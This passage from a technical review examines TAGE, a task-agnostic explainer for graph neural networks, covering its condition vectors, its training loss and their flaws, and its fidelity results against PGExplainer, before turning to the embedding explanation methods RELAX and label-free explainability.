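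Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the condition vector usable when a prediction is confident, unless the gradient is exactly zero. In a head with a single linear layer, weights w and a sigmoid output q, the gradient of q is q(1 − q)w. At q = 0.999 this is about 250 times smaller than at q = 0.5, but it points in the same direction, so the rescaled vectors are the same. The heads in the experiments have two layers, however, so two molecules usually get different condition vectors for the same task.

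The condition vector also depends on which class the head predicts. If the same linear head predicts that the molecule is non-toxic, the highest probability is 1 − q and its gradient is −q(1 − q)w, so the ReLU keeps exactly the dimensions it would have dropped for "toxic". To explain a class that the head did not predict, the user differentiates that class's probability instead, without changing the embedding explainer.

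For a task about whole graphs, the embedding explainer scores the edge between nodes i and j by

w_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j] ⊗ σ(f(p)))

Here [z_i ; z_j] is the two node embeddings joined end to end, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that outputs one number. If each embedding has d entries, the joined vector has 2d, so the learned linear map f turns the d entries of p into 2d. Xie and colleagues call σ the activation function. It is a sigmoid in their training loss, and the example below assumes it is also a sigmoid here.

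With a two-dimensional embedding, f might learn to give 3 for each dimension with weight 1 in p and −3 for each dimension with weight 0. The gate values are then 0.95 and 0.05, and they apply to every edge of the graph. One bond joins atoms with the embeddings (2, 0) and (1, 0), and another joins atoms with (0, 1) and (0, 2). For p = (1, 0), the first bond's joined vector (2, 0, 1, 0) becomes (1.91, 0, 0.95, 0), while the second bond's vector (0, 1, 0, 2) shrinks to (0, 0.05, 0, 0.09). For p = (0, 1), the first bond's vector shrinks and the second's stays almost the same. An MLP that added up its inputs would therefore rank the first bond higher for p = (1, 0) and the second higher for p = (0, 1).

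For tasks about single nodes, the formula has a third embedding:

w_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j ; z_target] ⊗ σ(f(p)))

where z_target belongs to the node whose prediction the user wants to explain, and f now outputs 3d numbers. The same edge can matter for one node and not for another. In a two-layer network, for instance, an edge ten steps away from the target can have no influence on its embedding at all. The two endpoint embeddings don't contain the information about which node the user is asking about, and p doesn't reliably contain it either, because two nodes can have the same gradient. For a whole graph there is no such ambiguity, so z_i and z_j are enough.

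Finally, the explainer keeps the edges whose score exceeds a threshold. When graphs differ in size, Xie and colleagues instead keep the highest-scoring edges, up to a fixed percentage of each graph's edges.

The MLP receives only the endpoint embeddings and p, so two bonds whose atoms have identical embeddings must get identical scores under the same condition. This inevitably happens with two copies of a chemical group in similar surroundings. If either copy alone were enough for the prediction, marking just one would give a smaller explanation, but TAGE cannot score one above the other.

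### Training on random condition vectors

Xie and colleagues considered training the explainer on the task that had trained the encoder, such as reconstructing missing parts of a graph, but rejected this because they expected such explanations to have too little to do with later tasks. Instead, they draw an artificial condition p at random during training, and the explainer has to find the edges that matter to the embedding dimensions p weights heavily.

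They draw p from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, because they assume that a head usually depends strongly on only a few dimensions. The draws are less concentrated than that assumption suggests. If the entries are independent, a typical training condition for a 300-dimensional embedding has about 60% of its sum of squares in its 30 largest entries, compared with 44% for a normal distribution. The rest is spread over the other 270.

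The explainer selects a subgraph, and the frozen encoder turns both the whole graph and the subgraph into embeddings. The stated aim is to maximise

MI(p ⊗ E(G), p ⊗ E(subgraph of G))

averaged over random p. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. Taken literally, this objective barely involves the condition. Multiplying a dimension by any number except zero is reversible and so leaves mutual information unchanged, and a draw from a Laplace distribution is practically never exactly zero. For a given choice of subgraphs, almost every p would therefore give the same value.

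The condition has its effect through the way Xie and colleagues estimate mutual information, which is difficult to compute directly. They take a batch of N graphs and measure the agreement between graph i and the subgraph selected from graph j by

s_ij = Σ_k p_k² · z_ik · z̃_jk

where the sum runs over the embedding dimensions k, z_i is the embedding of graph i, and z̃_j is the embedding of the subgraph from graph j. Weighting both embeddings by p before multiplying them produces the square. Dimensions with large weights now dominate the agreement, and those with weights near zero hardly count.

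The explainer should make s_ij high when a graph is paired with its own subgraph and low when it is paired with another's. Xie and colleagues give two losses for this purpose. With the Jensen–Shannon estimator, the quantity to maximise is

(1/N) Σ_i log σ(s_ii) + 1/(N² − N) Σ_{i≠j} log(1 − σ(s_ij))

They print this expression with an instruction to minimise it, which has to be a slip. If s_ii rises from −2 to 2, log σ(s_ii) rises from −2.13 to −0.13, so minimising would drive each subgraph's embedding away from that of its own graph. The second loss, InfoNCE, has the right sign as printed. It minimises

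−(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_ij) ]

Xie and colleagues also describe the two estimators as upper bounds on mutual information. But standard InfoNCE is a lower bound, which is suitable for maximisation because raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information increases.

Without the mismatched pairs, the explainer could raise the agreement by choosing any subgraph whose embedding has large values. A fragment that occurs in every molecule of the batch raises s_ij for all pairs, so it does little to reduce the loss. The loss favours edges that distinguish a graph from the others in the batch along the weighted dimensions. This usually suits a classifier, which also depends on differences between molecules, but it isn't quite the same as preserving the embedding. In a matching pair, a subgraph with twice the original value in an important dimension scores higher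 than one that reproduces the value exactly.

Keeping every edge would usually satisfy this objective well, since the subgraph's embedding would equal the graph's. Xie and colleagues therefore penalize the size of the subgraph. The explainer then has to remove edges, and removing those that contribute little to the weighted dimensions worsens the objective least.

Training the explainer requires graphs, an encoder and random numbers, but no labels or heads. Xie and colleagues could therefore train the explainer for molecules on ZINC, the same large unlabelled collection they had used for the encoder. When a real head is added later, its condition vector is one more weighting of the embedding dimensions. Whether the explainer handles that vector well depends on how closely it resembles the random ones used in training.

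This training also favors explainers that use their condition, because the same graph appears with many different weightings and the best subgraph may differ between them. Dabkowski and Gal's training did not do this when their network received only true labels. The effect is weaker if all the encoder's dimensions depend on much the same atoms, or if the random weightings are so diffuse that they differ little in effect. One generic subgraph per molecule would then score almost as well.

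TAGE's training rewards sufficient subgraphs, because it compares the embedding of the whole graph with the embedding of the part the explainer keeps. Fidelity depends on how much the prediction changes when one deletes the marked edges, and TAGE's loss, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's, does not cover deletion. In a molecule like the one with three toxic groups, keeping one group might preserve most of the relevant dimensions, while deleting it would hardly change the prediction. The size penalty also favours marking one group over marking three.

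### Explaining a single embedding dimension

TAGE can also take a one-hot vector instead of a head's condition vector, with a 1 in dimension k and 0 elsewhere. The agreement for a matching pair then reduces to z_ik · z̃_ik, so when dimension k is positive, the important edges are those that keep it large.

Xie and colleagues tried this on molecules, choosing dimensions with large values, and found that different dimensions corresponded to different substructures. For four molecules from SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, they also report the fidelity for the SIDER head after removing the top 10% of bonds. They compare the condition vector from that head with two one-hot vectors.

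| Molecule | Condition from the head | First single dimension | Second single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.807 | 0.355 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.265 | 0.183 |

These figures work as a rough wrong-condition test, though they were not designed as one. Changing the condition changed the explanation, and the head's own condition was never worse than the alternatives. For the third molecule, one dimension gave the same fidelity as the head's full condition vector, presumably because both selected the same bonds. However, four molecules chosen for display are not much evidence, and using a one-hot vector changes the condition more drastically than switching between real tasks.

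The one-hot vectors are also far from the training vectors, which give every dimension some weight, so the explainer has to extrapolate to explain a single dimension.

Papanikou and Pitoura object that explaining individual dimensions does not explain the embedding as a whole. TAGE's architecture accepts a vector of ones, which weights all dimensions equally, but that would be another merging rule like those Bertolini and colleagues compare, with no special reason to prefer it.

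### What dropping negative gradients removes

Embedding dimensions can count for or against a prediction, but p contains only those that count for it. In the three-head example, head A has the gradient (1, 0) and head C, which subtracts z₂ from z₁, has (1, −1). Dividing C's gradient by its length gives (0.71, −0.71), and the ReLU turns this into (0.71, 0). C's condition vector therefore points in the same direction as A's. It is shorter, but this shows at most that something is missing, not which dimension C subtracts.

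The correct attributions are (2, 1, 0) for A and (2, 0, −2) for C. Both rank the inputs in the same order, so the only harm in treating C like A is that x₂ gets some credit. A head that computes z₁ − 3z₂ also gets a condition vector in the direction (1, 0), so the explainer again ranks x₁ first and x₂ second. But setting x₁ to zero lowers this head's score by 2, while setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2. If the explanation marks both inputs, deleting them leaves the score unchanged, whereas deleting x₁ alone would have lowered it by 2.

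Real inputs have the same structure whenever one part of a molecule affects both a dimension that supports the prediction and one that opposes it. This overlap is likely, since encoders spread information across many dimensions.

Keeping the negative entries would not solve the problem. The training loss squares p, so a weight of −1 trains the explainer to preserve a dimension just as a weight of 1 does. For C, the explainer would learn to preserve z₁ and z₂ equally and would rate x₃ as highly as x₁, although removing x₃ raises C's score. With this loss, dropping the negative entries is the better choice.

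Fixing the problem would require a different measure of agreement. One candidate multiplies the weighted sums, (Σ_k p_k z_ik) · (Σ_k p_k z̃_jk), instead of summing the weighted products. With p = (1, −1), each sum is z₁ − z₂, which is C. Training would then amount to explaining random linear heads, including the terms they subtract. The disadvantage is that this reduces each embedding to a single number. Xie and colleagues consider comparing embeddings a strength of TAGE because very different embeddings can lead to the same prediction, which makes matching predictions a weaker guide for training. An experiment could show whether a signed version would do better, and it would take little effort.

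Gradients are easier to replace. Xie and colleagues point out that the embedding explainer can work with any downstream explainer, so one could instead set each embedding dimension to zero in turn and record how far the head's output falls. This requires one run of the head per dimension, which takes little compute for a two-layer head. It would also give a useful condition for a head such as D = min(z₁, 2), whose gradient is zero when z₁ is above 2.

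### Positive and negative training vectors

A Laplace distribution centred on zero is equally likely to produce negative and positive numbers. The square in the loss removes the effect of sign, so the conditions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) should yield the same subgraph. But the explainer receives p unsquared, and its gate's output depends on the sign.

This makes the gate hard to train. The gate should be open for a dimension with a large positive or negative weight and closed for one with a weight near zero. A linear map followed by a sigmoid can't do this, because if its value rises as p_k goes from 0 to 3, it must fall as p_k goes from 0 to −3. Each dimension appears twice in the joined vector, once for each endpoint, so the explainer could open one copy for positive weights and the other for negative ones, and the MLP could combine the results. But it would be simpler for training to keep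 the weights of f small, which would leave the gate half open for every value of p_k and give the condition almost no effect.

The explainer would also never have trained on the kind of vector it receives in use. The ReLU ensures that a real head's condition vector has no negative entries, whereas only about one in 10⁹⁰ random vectors with 300 independent entries of either sign has none.

None of this would apply if the training code took absolute values of the random vectors or passed them through the same ReLU. Xie and colleagues describe sampling from a Laplace distribution but mention neither step. The one-hot results suggest that the trained explainer does respond to its condition, so either the implementation removes the signs or the MLP compensates for them. Training the explainer once with signed vectors and once with non-negative ones would show how much the signs matter.

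### Limits that Xie and colleagues acknowledge

TAGE uses one small network in place of many, and Xie and colleagues accept that it may lack the capacity when the model, the task or the data are too complicated. They suggest using a larger explainer, fine-tuning as in ReFine, or returning to task-specific explainers. The last two options bring back some of the work for each graph or task that TAGE was meant to avoid.

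A second limit is that the data used to train the explainer may differ from the data it has to explain. Any explainer that learns from one set of inputs and runs on others has this weakness, including PGExplainer. Xie and colleagues select a percentage of edges to allow for graphs of different sizes, but otherwise leave the problem to further research. TAGE may also face a shift in its task vectors, which PGExplainer does not use. It trains on random weightings and then receives the gradients of real heads, which may concentrate on dimensions that vary together or that the random weightings never emphasised jointly.

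The third limit is that TAGE needs node embeddings as inputs, so it can't be applied directly when only a model's predictions are available. Xie and colleagues suggest two workarounds. The first is to train a surrogate model to imitate the original and explain that instead, though the explanation is then only as good as the imitation. The second is to identify nodes by some other representation of their features and surroundings, since the MLP uses the embeddings mainly to identify the edge it is scoring. This would remove the need for node embeddings as inputs, but the training loss would still require the encoder's embedding of every subgraph, and the condition vector would still require the gradient of the head.

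## TAGE compared with explainers trained for one task

Xie and colleagues found that TAGE explains each head better than a PGExplainer trained only on that head's task, even though one would expect a specialist to do better than an explainer that serves many heads.

The TAGE experiments used three datasets. For each dataset, an encoder was trained without labels and frozen, and then a separate two-layer head was fitted for every task.

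- The molecules come from four datasets: BACE (does the molecule inhibit the enzyme β-secretase 1?), HIV (does it stop the virus from replicating?), BBBP and SIDER. The encoder is a five-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN), which simply adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours.
- The proteins come from PPI, a dataset of protein interactions in 24 human tissues. Each protein has 121 yes-or-no labels for its functions, and Xie and colleagues tested the first five. The encoder is a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which also adds up neighbours' vectors but first scales them by how many connections the nodes have.
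- The shop network comes from the private logs of an online store, with 5.9 million buyers, products, sellers and reviews and 63 million links between them. Three heads detect fraudulent buyers, sellers and reviews.

Xie and colleagues trained one PGExplainer per task and scored each one on every task in the collection. They trained one TAGE explainer per collection and gave it the condition vector of whichever head they were testing. The scores are fidelities at equal sparsity, but Xie and colleagues don't report the sparsity level.

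### Molecules

| Scored on | PGExplainer trained on BACE | PGExplainer trained on HIV | PGExplainer trained on BBBP | PGExplainer trained on SIDER | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.252 | 0.007 | 0.026 | −0.151 | 0.378 |
| HIV | −0.001 | 0.473 | 0.013 | −0.060 | 0.595 |
| BBBP | 0.001 | −0.056 | 0.182 | −0.252 | 0.193 |
| SIDER | 0.012 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.444 | 0.521 |

The PGExplainers average a fidelity of 0.338 on their own tasks and about −0.04 on the others. A negative fidelity means that deleting the marked bonds made the model more confident. The explainer trained on SIDER accounts for nearly all of the negative average, and without it the average on other tasks is zero. TAGE averages 0.422 and beats the specialist in every row, although its lead on BBBP is only 0.011.

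So a PGExplainer is useless here outside its own task. But each task has its own set of molecules, so the test changes the molecules as well as the head. For example, an explainer trained on HIV and scored on BACE is applied to larger molecules, with 34 atoms on average instead of 26. The change in molecules may cause some of the failure.

TAGE's explainer also learned from more data, two million ZINC molecules, while each PGExplainer learned from one dataset (about 1,500 molecules for BACE). But the extra molecules don't explain TAGE's lead, because its average fell only from 0.422 to 0.415 when Xie and colleagues trained it on the individual datasets.

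### Proteins and the shop network

The protein results are a cleaner test of transfer, because the proteins and their interactions stay the same and only the head changes.

| Scored on | PGExplainer trained on task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 0.184 | −0.005 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.271 |
| Task 1 | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.300 |
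| Task 2 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.024 | 0.097 | 0.499 |
| Task 3 | 0.075 | −0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 | 0.040 | 0.289 |
| Task 4 | 0.035 | −0.021 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.242 | 0.330 |

PGExplainer averages 0.246 on the task it was trained for and 0.040 on other tasks, while TAGE averages 0.338. Most explainers fail on most other tasks, but the one trained on task 2 scores 0.223 on task 4, nearly as much as task 4's own explainer. The explainer trained on task 4 transfers less well to task 2, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.345 for task 2's own explainer. The two protein functions probably depend on some of the same interactions.

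In the shop network, the claim that specialists don't transfer breaks down.

| Scored on | PGExplainer trained on buyers | PGExplainer trained on sellers | PGExplainer trained on reviews | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 0.201 | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.271 |
| Sellers | 0.547 | 0.325 | 0.113 | 0.652 |
| Reviews | 0.418 | 0.126 | 0.231 | 0.569 |

The explainer trained on buyers explains the seller head much better than the sellers' own explainer does, and the same is true for reviews. On average, PGExplainers score slightly higher on other tasks (0.258) than on their own (0.252). Using the buyers' explainer for all three tasks would work better than training a separate one for each. Xie and colleagues still cite this table as part of their evidence that task-specific explainers fail to generalise.

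Scores can be safely compared only along a row, where the head stays the same. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that scores based on a model's outputs become unreliable across models with different output scales and decision boundaries, and heads differ in the same ways. The buyers' explainer scores 0.547 on sellers and 0.201 on buyers, but this doesn't show that it explains sellers better. TAGE also scores lowest on buyers, which suggests that deleting links has less effect on that head.

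The most likely reason for the transfer is that the three tasks overlap. Fraudulent sellers need buyers and reviews, so the same links may reveal all three. If so, one explanation can serve several heads that use the same evidence, and conditioning on the task adds less.

### The many-to-one argument

Xie and colleagues accept that an explainer trained for one task should outperform TAGE, especially when the two have about the same number of parameters. They attribute TAGE's lead to its training on embeddings. Very different embeddings can lead to the same prediction, so PGExplainer, which matches predictions, can select subgraphs whose embeddings are far from the original graph's.

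This argument has a gap. Fidelity measures only the prediction, and information that a head discards can't affect its prediction. In the three-head example from the first section, head A ignores z₂, so preserving z₂ doesn't improve the fidelity of an explainer for A. TAGE's own condition vector for A, (1, 0), also gives z₂ no weight.

Confident predictions could close the gap. The head D = min(z₁, 2) stops responding once z₁ reaches 2, and z₁ is 3 at the input (1, 1, 1). (This example assumes D is slightly rounded, so that its slope there is small but not zero and TAGE gets a usable condition.) Keeping x₁ alone gives z₁ = 2, which is enough for the full prediction, so an explainer that matches predictions gains nothing by ranking x₂ above x₃. An explainer that matches z₁ does rank x₂ higher, because adding x₂ raises z₁ from 2 to 3. If each explainer marks two inputs, the one that matches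 predictions may mark x₁ and x₃, and deleting them lowers D by 1. The one that matches z₁ marks x₁ and x₂, and deleting those lowers D by 2.

Matching embeddings can therefore raise fidelity when the input contains more evidence than the head needs. If this happens in TAGE, its lead should be largest on confident predictions. Xie and colleagues don't separate confident predictions from uncertain ones, but breaking down their scores by confidence would be enough to test this.

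Theoretical work also shows how badly supervision by labels can fail. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, study the objective of making a subgraph small but informative about the label. They prove that, for a broad class of tasks, an explainer can satisfy this objective perfectly with subgraphs that merely encode the label. For example, it could output one arbitrary bond for every toxic molecule and a different one for every safe molecule, which would reveal the label to anyone who knew the code but explain nothing.

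The theorem by Huang and colleagues shows that an objective based on labels can be too weak, but not that PGExplainer's is. As they point out, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already run the original model on the subgraph and compare its prediction with the label. This closes the loophole, because an arbitrary bond won't make the model predict "toxic".

Two other explanations for TAGE's lead fit the results about as well. The first is that TAGE uses a condition vector that PGExplainer doesn't receive, which depends on the class that the head predicts and on the embedding of the graph being explained. Huang and colleagues show that PGExplainer decides on each part of a graph from that part's local neighbourhood alone, and argue that this causes errors when any of several fragments can produce the label. TAGE's edge scores also start from local embeddings, but the condition vector adds information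 about the whole molecule.

The second is that some of the PGExplainers learned poorly. The buyers' explainer scored 0.547 on the seller head, but the one trained for that head scored only 0.325, so its training presumably missed a better result that the architecture allowed. Xie and colleagues mention a similar case on BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset where the correct edges are known. TAGE scored 0.999 out of 1 at identifying those edges, against the 0.963 published for PGExplainer, but Xie and colleagues note that some re-implementations of PGExplainer also reach 0.999.

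To separate these possibilities, one could train the same one-task explainer twice, once by matching predictions and once by matching embeddings weighted for that head. Xie and colleagues changed the loss, the inputs and the training procedure together, so their many-to-one account is plausible but untested.

### Where the time saving begins

On the protein data, Xie and colleagues measured 7,117 seconds to train a PGExplainer for one task and 427 seconds to explain that task's predictions. TAGE took 1,405 seconds to train, once, and 583 seconds per task. For T tasks, the totals in seconds are

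PGExplainer: 7,544 · T

TAGE: 1,405 + 583 · T

TAGE is already faster for a single task, taking 1,988 seconds against PGExplainer's 7,544. (The paper's table prints 7,604 for PGExplainer, apparently an arithmetic error.) For all 121 tasks, TAGE would need about 20 hours, PGExplainer 10.6 days, and GNNExplainer, at 20,040 seconds per task, 28 days. TAGE would then be 12.7 times as fast as PGExplainer. More tasks could raise that ratio only to about 12.9 (7,544 / 583), because TAGE still needs 583 seconds to explain each task.

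TAGE saves time on the first task because it trained five times faster than a single PGExplainer, not because it shares one explainer across tasks. Training time depends on choices such as the number of passes over the data (TAGE made one). If a PGExplainer also trained in 1,405 seconds, it would take 1,832 seconds in total for one task, slightly less than TAGE. Two tasks would take 3,665 seconds with separate PGExplainers and 2,571 with TAGE, so the saving from sharing begins with the second task.

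Once trained, TAGE also takes about 156 seconds longer per task to explain the whole dataset. If a company explained new data of the same size every day, the extra time would cancel out the training time saved after about 46 days, even with very many heads. The company would still avoid training a new explainer whenever it added a head, which may matter more in practice.

### What the comparison leaves out

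Xie and colleagues computed every TAGE score in these tables with the correct condition. They did not run the explainer with another head's condition, the same vector for every head, or no condition, so the tables don't show how much of the 0.422 the condition contributes.

The poor scores of PGExplainers on other tasks don't show how much TAGE gains from its condition. A PGExplainer trained on HIV learns what matters for HIV, whereas a version of TAGE without a condition would learn what matters for the embedding as a whole, and might do reasonably well on all four molecule tasks. The shop results make this plausible, because the buyers' PGExplainer takes no condition yet reaches 73% to 84% of TAGE's fidelity on all three tasks. The protein results are evidence against it, since the best single PGExplainer averages 0.136 over the five tasks, about 40% of TAGE's average.

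A wrong-condition test would be easy to run. All four molecule heads take the same kind of embedding, so the HIV head can supply a condition for any BACE molecule without retraining the explainer. Training a version with a constant condition would take one more run, about 23 minutes on the protein data.

Xie and colleagues found that learned explainers often explain only one of a task's two classes well, and not always the one of interest. PGExplainer, for example, had a fidelity near zero on the positive class of SIDER. Xie and colleagues therefore report only the higher of the two classes' scores for every method and dataset. This makes every method look better than it would to a chemist who wants to know why a molecule has a property. The two scores in a table row may also be for different classes.

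The results also vary widely from input to input. On BACE, TAGE averages 0.378 ± 0.293 and its specialist 0.252 ± 0.340. Xie and colleagues don't define the spread, but it is probably the variation between molecules, since they report no error bars over repeated training runs. If they scored 150 molecules, a tenth of BACE, each average would have a standard error below 0.03, and the lead of 0.126 would be much larger than chance would explain. The lead of 0.011 on BBBP could be due to chance. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

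TAGE's lead on BACE also depends on the sparsity. In a second table in the paper, it leads PGExplainer by 0.083 at a sparsity of 0.90, 0.179 at 0.85, 0.078 at 0.80 and only 0.015 at 0.75. PGExplainer's score of 0.252 at 0.90 is the same as in the main table, but TAGE's is 0.335 instead of the main table's 0.378. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. On HIV and protein task 2, they claim an advantage for TAGE only at the higher sparsities.

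None of these tables includes a random baseline. In Yuan and colleagues' survey, random marking reached 0.12 on BBBP. That was for a different model, but it makes 0.193 for TAGE and 0.182 for PGExplainer look modest.

### When deleting edges creates unfamiliar graphs

All of this evidence relies on fidelity, which can be misleading because deleting the marked edges can leave a graph unlike anything the model saw in training. The prediction may then fall because the graph is unfamiliar, whether or not the deleted edges were important.

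*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a robust fidelity measure that removes each marked edge with a probability of only 0.1, so the altered graphs stay close to real ones. The measure averages the fall in the prediction over 50 random draws.

They tested both measures on datasets where the correct explanation is known. They removed some edges from the correct subgraph and added wrong ones, producing steadily worse explanations. A good measure should fall as the errors increase, which gives a rank correlation of −1.

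| Dataset | GCN, ordinary fidelity | GCN, robust fidelity | GIN, ordinary fidelity | GIN, robust fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles (nodes) | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid (nodes) | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs (graphs) | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Ordinary fidelity gave the wrong sign in half of the cases. It worked perfectly for a GIN on molecules, the combination in TAGE's molecule experiments. For a GCN that classifies nodes, as in the protein experiments, it was slightly misleading. This is only a weak reason to trust the molecule scores more than the protein scores, because the two node datasets are small artificial graphs.

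Robust fidelity avoids strange graphs by making small changes, but small changes miss redundant evidence. Zheng and colleagues don't discuss this drawback. In mutagenic molecules, the correct explanation is often a nitro group with two marked bonds. With a deletion probability of 0.1, 81% of the draws delete neither bond and only 1% delete both. In the molecule with three toxic groups from the first section, the prediction falls only when all three are damaged together, so marking them would barely improve the robust fidelity score.

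Unfamiliar graphs can also affect TAGE's training. *GInX-Eval* (2023) shows that when a GIN receives only the explanation of a toxic molecule, its embedding can lie closer to those of non-toxic molecules. TAGE computes embeddings of such fragments at every training step. Its loss pushes each fragment's embedding towards that of the full molecule, which may correct some of the distortion but may also favour fragments whose embeddings match only by coincidence.

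Even the instruction to remove an edge is ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing the message that passes along it. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each with a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, whereas silencing their messages leaves it at 1/3 and gives the node a much smaller value.

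For a GIN that adds up its neighbours, deletion and silencing give the same result, and Di Mauro and colleagues confirmed this on nine datasets. For GCNs and attention-based graph networks, they made one edge ranking based on deletion and another based on silencing, then scored each ranking by both procedures. The choice of scoring procedure changed the rankings' relative fidelity in 10 of 11 cases. In nine, each ranking scored higher than the other under the procedure it was built with. This problem shouldn't affect TAGE's molecule scores as long as the test removes bonds and leaves the atoms in place. It could affect the protein scores, and Xie and colleagues don't specify which procedure they used.

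*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) attributes some low fidelity scores to models that generalise poorly to altered graphs, rather than to poor explanations, and adds that fidelity can favour explanations with superfluous parts. These problems make a difference of a few hundredths hard to interpret, but they do not obviously favour TAGE over PGExplainer within a row, because both explainers are tested with the same model and the same deletions.

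### Independent tests

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) re-ran TAGE, which they call TAGExplainer, alongside other graph explainers. They trained a separate model for each dataset on a single task, so their results can't show whether conditioning on the task works. They measured sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the explanation alone produces the same prediction as the whole graph.

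No explainer was best on every dataset. Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, a method based on the model's decision regions, rather than TAGE. But when they scored the trained explainers only on held-out graphs, PGExplainer consistently did worse than the others, including TAGE. Although Kosan and colleagues used a different measure and different models, this result supports Xie and colleagues' finding that TAGE can beat PGExplainer even on one task.

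Kosan and colleagues also trained each explainer three times from different random starting points and compared the 10 edges it ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both selections divided by the number in either. Averaged over six datasets, it was 0.65 for TAGE, 0.63 for PGExplainer, 0.83 for RCExplainer and 0.46 for GNNExplainer. TAGE's lowest overlap was 0.36, between two runs on MUTAG. The molecules in MUTAG have about 20 bonds on average, so two random selections of 10 bonds would overlap by about 0.33. A single training run, as in Xie and colleagues' tables, can therefore give an explanation that depends largely on the random starting point.

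Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, build the random baseline into the score. They delete up to 100 edges in the order given by an explanation, stopping when the prediction changes, and repeat this with random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the model's output more than a random order has. A score of about 0.5 means the explanation is no better than random, though ties count as failures and can lower the score.

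Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten node and edge tasks. On node classification, Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored 0.86 for edges, and GNNExplainer scored 0.54. Input×Gradient took 0.01 seconds per explanation and GNNExplainer took 0.87. They excluded PGExplainer because it didn't meet their requirements, which included an open-source licence and scores for both edges and features. TAGE was not among the eight, and none of the tasks classified whole graphs such as molecules.

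Still, the success of Input×Gradient shows that TAGE needs a fuller comparison with gradient methods, which can also explain any number of heads. Xie and colleagues plot fidelity curves for Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which need no training, but they claim an advantage for TAGE only over other learned explainers. Their score matrices compare TAGE only with PGExplainer. A company with 121 heads would also want to know whether TAGE explains them better than a single backward pass through each head.

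## Explaining an embedding by similarity, with and without chosen examples

TAGE and gradient methods both need a head to explain a prediction, but sometimes there is no head. A laboratory that publishes an encoder rarely knows which heads other people will fit to it, and some uses, such as image search and clustering, compare or group embeddings directly. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, give another reason to study the encoder by itself. Two encoders can reach similar accuracy on a test task while relying on different features of the images, so accuracy doesn't show which features an encoder uses.

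Without a head, an explanation method still needs a single number as its target, or a way to merge hundreds of maps into one.

### RELAX

RELAX hides random parts of an image and records how much the embedding changes direction. It first computes the embedding h of the whole image. It then multiplies the image by a random mask M, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and computes the embedding h̄ of what is left. The cosine similarity s(h, h̄) is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After N masks, the importance of the pixel at position (i, j) is

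R_ij = (1/N) Σₙ s(h, h̄ₙ) · M_ij(n)

RELAX gives a pixel a high score if the embedding tends to keep its direction while that pixel is visible. The procedure is the same as in RISE, except that similarity replaces the class score. RELAX makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones to the size of the image, so that the mask hides patches rather than scattered pixels.

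Keeping the error below t with probability at least 1 − δ requires ln(2/δ) / (2t²) masks. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. By their formula, 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03, and an error below 0.01 would require about 26,500. The formula covers the worst case, so the real error may well be smaller.

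The main experiment tests explanations of three ResNet-50 encoders, one trained with labels and two, SimCLR and SwAV, trained on unlabelled photographs. SimCLR learns to give altered copies of the same photograph similar embeddings, and SwAV learns to match such copies to clusters. The baseline computes a gradient map for each embedding dimension and averages the maps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the highest-scoring pixel was on an object, for two collections of photographs.

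| Encoder | RELAX, VOC | Averaged gradients, VOC | RELAX, COCO | Averaged gradients, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 72.6 | 67.1 | 86.6 | 82.8 |
| SimCLR | 68.7 | 59.9 | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| SwAV | 67.8 | 60.0 | 84.7 | 76.3 |

Thirteen participants each chose their favourite explanation for ten images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or to a variant that removes its most uncertain pixels.

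The baseline is weak because it uses a plain average, which, as Bertolini and colleagues warn, lets positive and negative contributions cancel. The test also doesn't measure which object a map highlights. Because RELAX explains no particular class, Wickstrøm and colleagues merged the outlines of all objects in a photograph into one region. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map of the cat therefore scores as well as a map of the dog.

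The second measure, monotonicity, is meant to test whether the marked pixels matter to a classifier. RELAX scored 20.2 for SimCLR, against 15.3 for the best gradient baseline. But the classifier was AlexNet, a separate network, so this score is weak evidence of which pixels SimCLR itself depends on.

### The inner product as a target

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, leave the choice of attribution method open and supply only the number to explain. They hold the embedding z of the original input fixed and compare it with the embedding z̃ of an altered input:

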